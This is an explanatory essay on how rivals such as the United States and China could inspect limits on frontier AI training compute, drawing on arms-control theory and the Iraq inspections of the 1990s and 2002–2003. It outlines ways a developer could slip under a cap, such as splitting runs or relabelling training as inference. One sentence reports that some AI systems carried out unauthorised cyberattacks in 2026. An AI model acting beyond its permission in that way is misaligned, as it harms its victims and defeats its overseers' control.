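# Inspecting limits on frontier AI training runs between rivals: lessons from Iraq, North Korea and Iran

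## What a limit on training runs would restrict, and what inspectors would check

AI developers train their most capable systems by running very large calculations on specialised computer chips. A limit on training runs would restrict how large these calculations may be, when they may happen, or under what conditions. Researchers have drafted such limits mainly for rivals, above all the United States and China, each of which fears that the other will build a more powerful system first. Neither would take the other's word that it was complying, so inspectors would have to check. Whether they could do so depends on what the limit restricts, because they would have to look for different things under each kind of limit.

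### Models, chips and data centres

An AI model consists largely of numbers, up to trillions of them, called model weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model by using data to adjust its weights. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference and does not change the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Frontier models are among the most capable at a given time.

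Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. AI chips perform huge numbers of these at once. They are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. Data centres house thousands of chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and equates a site drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s.

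Most proposals limit computation because people worry about what a model can do, and nobody knows how to limit that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. They would prefer to cap capabilities, but concede that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is a crude substitute, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several practical advantages: frontier training needs a lot of it, the hardware is bulky enough to notice, the quantity is measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Chips are also harder to copy than data or algorithms.

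### What the proposals would restrict

The most common proposal is a cap, which forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, less than was used to train some models that were already public in 2025, and a tighter limit of 10²³ for further training of models that predate the treaty. Caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, a thousandfold spread that reflects how little anyone knows about the level of compute at which the danger starts.

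To check a cap on training runs, an inspector has to establish how much computation each run used in total. Counting the chips in a data center shows how fast a developer could compute, but not what the chips did or for how long. The inspector also needs to know where one run ends and the next begins, since a developer could stop just under the cap, save the weights, and resume training from them a month later under another name. The chips may also be in more than one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might together carry out one large run, so even small sites may be relevant to an inspection.

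A ban on all new training runs is a cap set at zero. Inspectors would have to establish that chips still serving customers do only inference, rather than add up the computation used for training. The task is far easier if the chips are off, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort. But a shutdown would take away services that people already use, and few governments would accept that for long.

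A pause is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. One example is the pause proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and would last until a new federal department had its full staff and had issued safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. (Fine-tuning is a short extra training run that adapts an existing model.) This would be hard to inspect, because fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model, so a low chip count or a modest power bill would be little evidence of compliance. Inspectors would have to show that the weights in use are the same as when the pause began.

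The last kind of limit lets a run go ahead under conditions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, these apply between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting, the developer submits its training code, training data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. On-site American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they must each approve in writing. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a halt if it sees worrying abilities.

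A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a different conditional scheme. It would set thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading the AI that already exists. Under either scheme, an inspector has to judge the content of the work. This is much more intrusive than measuring its quantity, because the code, data and methods are what a competitor would most like to see.

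### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 never sustains its peak speed in training, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At about 40 percent of peak, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. So:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer reaches the cap in 29 days with 100,000 such chips, or in 290 days with 10,000.

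Newer chips shorten the run. Nvidia rates its B200, from the generation after the H100, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the same 16-bit format. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, the run needs about 1.3 million chip-days, or 13 days on 100,000 chips and a little over four months on 10,000. Chips run faster still in coarser number formats, but Scher and colleagues keep this from becoming a loophole by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

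An inspector who visits once a year could easily miss a run of 13 days, so either someone must monitor the site continuously or the site must keep records good enough to reconstruct what its chips did between visits. Scher and colleagues limit unmonitored hardware to 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They set the limit this low because so few chips would take years to complete a large run. At 40 percent of peak performance, they would need about five years to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP.

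A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the developer with 10,000 H100s would reach it in 32 days instead of 290. Their draft therefore lets the technical body change the thresholds and also restricts research into better algorithms. The research restriction is much more controversial, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it.

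### Where training ends and use begins

In 2023 it was clear what a limit on training runs would restrict. Developers spent most of their training computation on pre-training, one long run in which a model learns to predict text. Inference, the use of the trained model, was a separate activity that came afterwards. The boundary between training and inference has since blurred, for two reasons.

One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment changes the weights, but both are part of one process, and the attempts can use much of the computation. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, which closes the most obvious loophole,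 but the definition would still be hard to apply. A developer might have a model write a million worked solutions, record this as ordinary inference, and use the best of them to train a successor months later at another site. A treaty would need to say whether generating the solutions counts towards the cap, and an inspector would need a way to trace them from one site to the other.

The other reason is that using more computing power for inference now directly makes a system more capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that what a system can do increasingly depends on the software built around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule triggered by training computation may soon be out of date. Developers also use their models to write research code and run experiments. A company could stay under every cap while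 using its chips to look for a more efficient way to train. The IFP scheme would allow inference for customers but not for certain automated research, although the chips do the same kind of arithmetic for both.

A cap would still have some value even if it caught only very large pre-training runs, which still take a great many chips and weeks of work. But a rival worried about the other side's progress, rather than its FLOP count, would have reason to ask inspectors to check more than the total compute used.

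Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build models instead of the models themselves, as American law does with finance and insurance companies. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of definition when the companies are under one government. It is less useful to two governments that distrust each other, because each would have to rely on the other's regulator.

### The vocabulary of checking

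Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement. No method can make that judgment certain. Scher and Thiergart describe verification tools as giving a party "greater confidence" that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

A state can do some of the monitoring without its rival's cooperation, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence tools known as national technical means. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, extend the term to informants, customs records and financial data. These sources may show that a large data centre exists, but they provide much weaker evidence of what its chips are computing.

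In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a facility or are stationed there, with the owner's consent. Wasil and colleagues distinguish visits to data centres, where inspectors would assess size and equipment, from visits to developers, where they would interview staff, audit documents and perhaps review code. They add that a data-centre visit could probably reveal an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

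Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. Negotiators might let inspectors count chips but not read the code, or read the code on site but not copy it. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule that bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility.

In routine inspections, inspectors visit sites that a party has declared. In a challenge inspection, they visit a site that another party has named as suspect, at short notice. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

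### Rival companies and rival states

Two American AI companies may distrust each other as much as two governments do, but both are subject to a government that can pass a law, send inspectors, demand records, and fine or close a company that refuses. It can also make a private agreement binding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, describes how that committee negotiates security terms with companies. By law, the terms must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the government makes the final decision if the companies object.

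No court can order a government to open a building and expect it to obey, though other states can threaten it, impose sanctions or even attack. Inspectors need the state's consent, which it can withdraw. A state can also cheat far more easily than a company. A company has to hide a training run from its own government, its electricity supplier and its staff, any of whom may talk, while a government may control the supplier, the customs service and the police. Scher and Thiergart therefore design their methods to work against well-resourced states, though they expect many to work on companies too.

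For an inspector, a contest between an American and a Chinese company is a contest between states, because neither government can compel the other country's firm. Even a domestic rule can fall short because it does not apply abroad, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

### The law in December 2026

The question became urgent in 2026 because AI systems were taking over more of the work of AI research (IFP) and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to talk (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,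 2026).

No binding limit has followed, in American federal law or between the United States and China. The accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. These concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, and none restricts the size or timing of a training run.

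*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. None of them has passed, and neither has the pause bill. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not forbid training them. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but it does not concern training and, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appears in no written statement from the talks.

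## Why a state that means to comply may still refuse inspectors

A government that refuses inspectors often has something to hide, but the secret need not be a violation. Inspectors who come to count missiles also see how well the base is guarded, and a rival could use that knowledge in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built the theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* on this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. They wrote about weapons, but their theory applies to AI training to the extent that governments see frontier models as a source of power over each other.

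### Why rivals arm when a deal would be cheaper

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Much of this spending only offsets what rivals spend. If two states could foresee how an arms race would end, they could agree now on the political settlement it would produce, skip the weapons and share the savings, but states rarely do this.

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree on arms limits, is incomplete. A state can relieve that fear by letting its rival inspect its factories, which outsiders can check even though they cannot check a government's resolve. The main question is then why states refuse these inspections.

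In their model, a state that may arm and a state that monitors it bargain over a dispute in a series of rounds. In each round, the monitoring state either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If it accepts, it then secretly chooses whether to invest in weapons. If the investment fails, the arming state must invest again in the next round to get another chance. If the investment succeeds, the monitoring state finds out, because the arming state wants to use its new weapons to get better terms.

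When a state admits inspectors, allows overflights or hands over records, the monitoring state no longer has to rely only on its own means, such as satellites and spies. This openness makes any cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's chances in a war or an arms race. For example, inspectors can recruit informants or note down targets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the arming state arms and stays closed if there is no deal. The monitoring state already knows about the weapons programme, so staying closed serves only to deny the monitoring state an advantage in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix.

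### How likely detection has to be

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and gets better terms in return. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the better terms end and the two go back to arming or fighting. A deal without inspectors is possible when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating for one round. It spends k on the attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapons, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses and it doesn't have them, so W − V is what it gains by succeeding. The discount factor δ is less than 1 because that gain comes a round later and states value later gains less.

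The left-hand side is what a state risks losing by cheating. S is the surplus, the total that the two states save by having a deal, and the monitoring state can offer at most S as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because a successful attempt becomes visible, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it. The monitoring state detects a failed attempt with probability τ.

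Some invented numbers show how the condition works. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 0.5, k = 0.05 and W − V = 3.5. Then:

Gain from cheating: −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.265

Expected loss: 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5 = 0.045 + 0.405τ

The loss is at least as large as the gain when τ is about 0.54 or more, so the monitoring state needs at least about a 54 percent chance, in each round, of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. At that level, a state that kept cheating until it succeeded or was caught would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding.

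Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises quickly if cheating works faster or brings a larger prize. Raising λ alone from 0.10 to 0.12 raises the required detection chance from 0.54 to 0.69, and raising W − V alone from 3.5 to 4 raises it to 0.65. With AI, cheating could be fast and the prize large, since a forbidden run might take only a couple of weeks and nobody knows how much power the resulting model would bring.

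The amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on where the limit is set. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would probably need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when a state is already allowed a hundred.

### How much openness is safe

The two states do not need inspectors if satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement. Otherwise, the arming state can allow more access until the chance of detection is high enough. If inspectors can go anywhere without notice, that chance could in principle reach 100 percent.

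Coe and Vaynman show that if openness gave the monitoring state no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This holds even for a fast and decisive weapon, which might seem impossible to control. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off for having signed, and both states would save the cost of the race.

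A deal is harder to reach when openness would help the monitoring state attack. That state must prefer the deal to attacking a rival it can now see clearly, and the arming state must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and building weapons, so each needs a large enough share of what they are dividing. As openness increases, an attack becomes more attractive, and the monitoring state needs a larger share to leave its rival alone. The security requirement is the limit on openness beyond which no division satisfies both states.

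If the required detection chance is again 0.54 and the arming state can safely allow monitoring up to a ceiling of 0.8, any level between the two would support a deal. If the ceiling is 0.4, there would be no deal, even if the arming state fully intended to comply, because the monitoring state would still insist on 0.54. Both ceilings, like the other numbers, are illustrations, not estimates for any real negotiation.

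The two levels depend partly on what the agreement limits. Plants that produce the uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without access to many other sites. Turning the material into a weapon is quicker and takes less space, and a state could do it at many military bases. Inspectors would have to visit those bases to check a ban on it, and would see much there that is unrelated to the ban. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases.

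The limit on inspection also depends on the state. Inspectors learn little new in a country where newspapers report on the armed forces and private companies own the relevant sites. They learn much more where the government keeps such things secret and the same organisation guards both the weapons and the ruler. The main example is Iraq before 2003.

A limit on AI training would bind both rivals, but in the basic model only one state can arm. The appendix extends the model to two states that each arm and monitor the other. The main results hold, but both states must now be safe enough, and there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

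### Warships, aircraft and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the signatories did not need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers kept track of the work. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. A navy could have added a little tonnage without anyone noticing, but not enough to matter. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

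The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Spies and newspapers were not enough to verify such limits, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, accepted that this had been effective.

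France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because, according to its internal papers, some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which the Admiralty thought tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials also worried that inspections might reveal too much, in their case to Japanese inspectors about the defences of the Philippines.

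These papers are good evidence that the trade-off influenced decisions at the time, because officials wrote them for each other and not for the public. But the British case does not fit the model exactly. In the model, the danger is that the monitoring state will use what it learns against its rival. Part of Britain's fear was that France, a friendly power, would stop believing the British promise to defend it. Inspection can therefore harm the inspected state even when the inspectors come from a friendly country.

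The Cold War is a closer comparison. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had private doubts about them, according to records cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, partly because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads.

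In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which had no inspectors. By then their satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, but not reliably the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers but not missiles. This match between what the two sides limited and what their satellites could see supports the theory better than the fact that they reached a deal.

Other things had changed besides satellites. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more credit to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, and space rockets took off from well-known sites that looked quite different. This matters for AI because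 a sharper camera does not help if the permitted activity looks the same as the forbidden one.

### What this implies for AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by two features. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, the monitoring state needs more access. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one thing is more likely to learn about others. They examined 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, and found the following pattern:

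| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on intelligence or on limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

Nuclear technology is the most useful comparison. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But a state can let them in without revealing much about its armed forces.

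"Dual Use Deception" places AI among the technologies for which arms control is hardest. Military and civilian systems look alike from outside, inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart, and both armed forces and companies will use AI for many purposes. The paper suggests that governments should restrict how states use such technologies rather than limit the technologies themselves, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

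This is a serious objection to inspecting AI, but it applies less directly to a limit on training runs. The data set behind it covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not test whether states could agree to limit chips. More importantly, a cap on training runs would apply whatever the model was for. An inspector would have to decide whether a run was training and how much computation it used, but not whether it was military. That is still hard, since inference and some kinds of training now overlap, but it is a narrower question. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence, makes the related point that because a training cluster is a large physical installation, advanced chips do not fit neatly in the same category as biotechnology, which is very hard to inspect.

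Integration is the bigger problem for chips, because one data centre might train a commercial model, answer customers' requests and do work for an intelligence agency. Counting the chips would reveal little about this work, but it could not show what the chips had computed. Inspectors could learn much more from the code and logs, but they would also see trade secrets and perhaps military ones. A government could reduce the risk by moving its secret work to separate buildings, but its rival would then want to know what was in them.

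A cap would also restrict something with great civilian value, which a limit on missiles does not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories and talent. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out the harm that arms control can do to the civilian economy. For example, the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made tanks easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have harmed their civilian economies far too much.

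One way to account for these losses is to subtract them from the surplus, S. If lost civilian value reduces S in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.4, the required chance of detection rises from 0.54 to 0.71, because a cheater has less to lose when the deal saves the two states less.

### Objections to the theory

Earlier scholars of verification often blamed domestic politics for failed agreements, since hawks on one side or the other could usually block them. Coe and Vaynman reply in their appendix that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much harm it would do. If openness carried no risk, negotiators could satisfy the hawks by adding inspectors until their doubts were gone. On this view, domestic politics is an obstacle because the trade-off between assurance and the risks of openness is severe.

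The reply works against opponents who worry about verification, but some have other reasons, which more inspectors would not address. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must want a deal before monitoring matters. He was writing about nuclear weapons, and thought that leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow saw little harm in having no agreement. A government that seems eager also invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. He found it hard to imagine an agreement that no significant group in Congress would oppose.

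Some critics go further and say that the rivals' aims are incompatible. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve. In the model, rivals with hostile aims can still reach a deal, because adequate monitoring makes trust unnecessary and a state that expects to do well in an arms race can demand better terms for not racing. But this assumes that both sides roughly agree on how the race would go. If Washington and Beijing each expected to win, each would demand terms that the other would refuse, even with adequate monitoring.

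*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) explains success differently. It argues that agreements have succeeded when they served several purposes at once, including military advantage. Its example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and came out of the same talks as the SALT I limits on launchers. This account is compatible with the trade-off, since a treaty has to be both worth having and possible to monitor. But it makes the lack of a treaty, by itself, weak evidence that the trade-off prevented one.

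A simpler rival explanation is fear of cheating alone. Coe and Vaynman reject it because enough openness would remove that fear, which is convincing for warships or missiles but less certain for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check, such as the neutrons a missile's warhead gives off, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. An agreement that limited dangerous abilities could therefore fail because nobody knew how to check it, even if both sides gave inspectors full access. This objection applies less to a cap on computation, which can at least be measured.

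The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. According to a note in the paper, a modest rate of false alarms would not change the main results, but a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state might comply and still be punished. That rate would not have to be very high, because in the model one detected violation ends the deal for good. If innocent activity triggered an alarm in 5 percent of rounds, a state that always complied would have a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation within ten rounds.

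An inspector could well mistake a large batch of inference for training, whereas in naval arms control nobody was likely to mistake a cargo ship for a battleship. Governments would investigate an alarm before abandoning an agreement, but they would need more access to do so, and the accused state might already have shown as much as it safely could.

### Three ways to ease the trade-off

Rivals could appoint a third party that sees everything and tells them only whether each side has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this removes the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In practice, a state may fear that the third party will cover up evidence against its rival, or that the rival's spies will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead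 proposes adding a device to AI chips that could verify compliance without revealing the underlying work. Both sides would still have to trust the device, and its enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a determined state.

Better sensors can make inspectors unnecessary, as satellites did for SALT I, but they do not always make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) warns that the information that shows compliance can also be useful in a war. It argues that the effect of a new technology depends on whether it improves what a state can see by itself, whether the monitored state can control what it reveals, and whether the technology makes concealment easier or harder. A satellite that can find a large data centre improves what a rival can see by itself, but it also gives the rival a location that is useful for planning an attack.

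Open societies are easier to monitor from outside, so Coe and Vaynman expect two open rivals to reach agreements more often than a pair that includes a closed one. The United States and China are a pair of the second kind. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they usually asked for inspectors, while the Soviet Union usually refused them. The same could happen over AI. China can learn a good deal about American data centres from company announcements, local planning disputes and the press, whereas the United States would probably need inspectors to learn as much about China's.

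## Iraq: obstruction by a state with no weapons left to hide

Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. After the United States invaded in 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for them. According to its report, which Coe and Vaynman cite, Iraq had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once economic sanctions ended.

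American forces also captured recordings that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had made of meetings with his advisers. Scholars can therefore compare how Iraq treated the inspectors with what its leaders said in private and what weapons they had. Few other cases offer such a good test of whether obstruction shows guilt.

### The inspectors' mandate

The inspections were a condition of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq had 15 days to declare where all of these were. Sanctions would continue until Iraq complied, a heavy penalty for a country that had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals.

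The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. They had to find and eliminate what remained of Iraq's weapons and programmes, then monitor the country so that it did not start them again. Inspectors could choose any site and demand immediate entry. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, points out that Iraq had the burden of proving that it had disarmed, and the inspectors had to check its account.

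Inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq's account. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA had monitored the reactors Iraq declared while Iraq secretly enriched uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, described it as "a beat cop with a blindfold".

### Hiding past programmes, 1991–1995

In its first declaration, Iraq listed 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons, and falsely denied having a biological weapons programme. In June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September, officials held a team in a car park for four days because it had found documents about nuclear weapons. In July 1992, Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. According to a United Nations chronology, the evidence inspectors eventually gathered there was consistent with someone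 having removed material in the meantime.

Iraq was getting rid of its weapons at the same time. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, reconstructs the decisions from the captured recordings and from CIA studies made after the invasion. Saddam at first wanted to resume uranium enrichment, but he came to fear another attack and ordered officials to secretly destroy the weapons and many of the records. He expected that the inspectors would find nothing to contradict Iraq's declarations and that the sanctions would end soon. Officials admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew. At Rashdiya, where scientists had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

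Even so, by March 1998 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to UNSCOM (1998). They also uncovered much of what Iraq had concealed. On 1 July 1995, faced with their evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, though it still denied having put biological agents into weapons.

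Five weeks later, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told inspectors and American intelligence officers that Iraq had produced biological warheads for missiles and had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990. Officials in Baghdad did not know exactly what he had revealed, so they disclosed everything he could have known. They moved boxes of documents, computer disks and videotapes to his chicken farm, then hinted that the inspectors should look there. This allowed Iraq to blame Kamel for the concealment.

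The CIA concluded in 2004 that the handover had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, however, the handover made foreign analysts more suspicious of Iraq's later statements, because the new material showed that Iraq had deceived the inspectors more successfully than they had realised. American officials also concluded that defectors were more useful than inspectors. That was only partly fair, since UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit to the biological programme before Kamel fled, although it had not established the programme's extent.

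### Palaces and bodyguards, 1996–1998

UNSCOM now tried to find out how Iraq had hidden so much, which took the inspectors away from factories and towards the organisations that protected Saddam. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. The Special Republican Guard, an elite military force, had a similar double role. Inspectors who tried to enter its bases in March and June 1996 faced standoffs, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

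That June, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, reached a compromise with Iraq: inspectors could enter any site but would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. This form of managed access did not end the obstruction. In November 1997, Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff. In January 1998, it stopped a team led by the American inspector Scott Ritter from working and called him a spy, which the United States denied (Deseret News, *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis*, 1998).

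The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad in February and agreed special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites. Access improved for a few months. But on 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM and restricted the IAEA's work, and on 31 October it stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether, according to the United Nations (1998). In November, under threat of attack, Iraq promised full cooperation. UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, reported on 15 December that Iraq had not kept the promise.

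The inspectors left the next day, and American and British forces began bombing. In four days they fired more than 425 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs, according to CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018). Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, so the bombing failed if its purpose was to make Iraq admit them.

The complaint about spies had some basis. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had acknowledged collecting intelligence through UNSCOM. Iraq had been intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence.

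UNSCOM had a practical reason for these contacts, because it was looking for things Iraq had hidden and had no intelligence service of its own. Keiger (2006) compares it with the commission that supervised German disarmament in the 1920s and finds that, in both cases, the lack of independent intelligence made inspectors easier to defy and their impartiality easier to challenge. In Iraq, one of the governments supplying the intelligence was also trying to overthrow the regime.

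### The return of the inspectors, 2002–2003

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, when an American invasion seemed likely. This time inspectors had little trouble with access. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that they arrived at every site without notice and almost always got in promptly. They saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

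UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 missiles of a type whose range slightly exceeded the permitted limit. They also found 231 illegal missile engines, 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard agent. The IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. But cooperation was limited, and inspectors managed to see only 14 of the 54 scientists they had asked to interview in private.

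*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), by UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, gives 17 March as the last day of inspections. The invasion began two days later.

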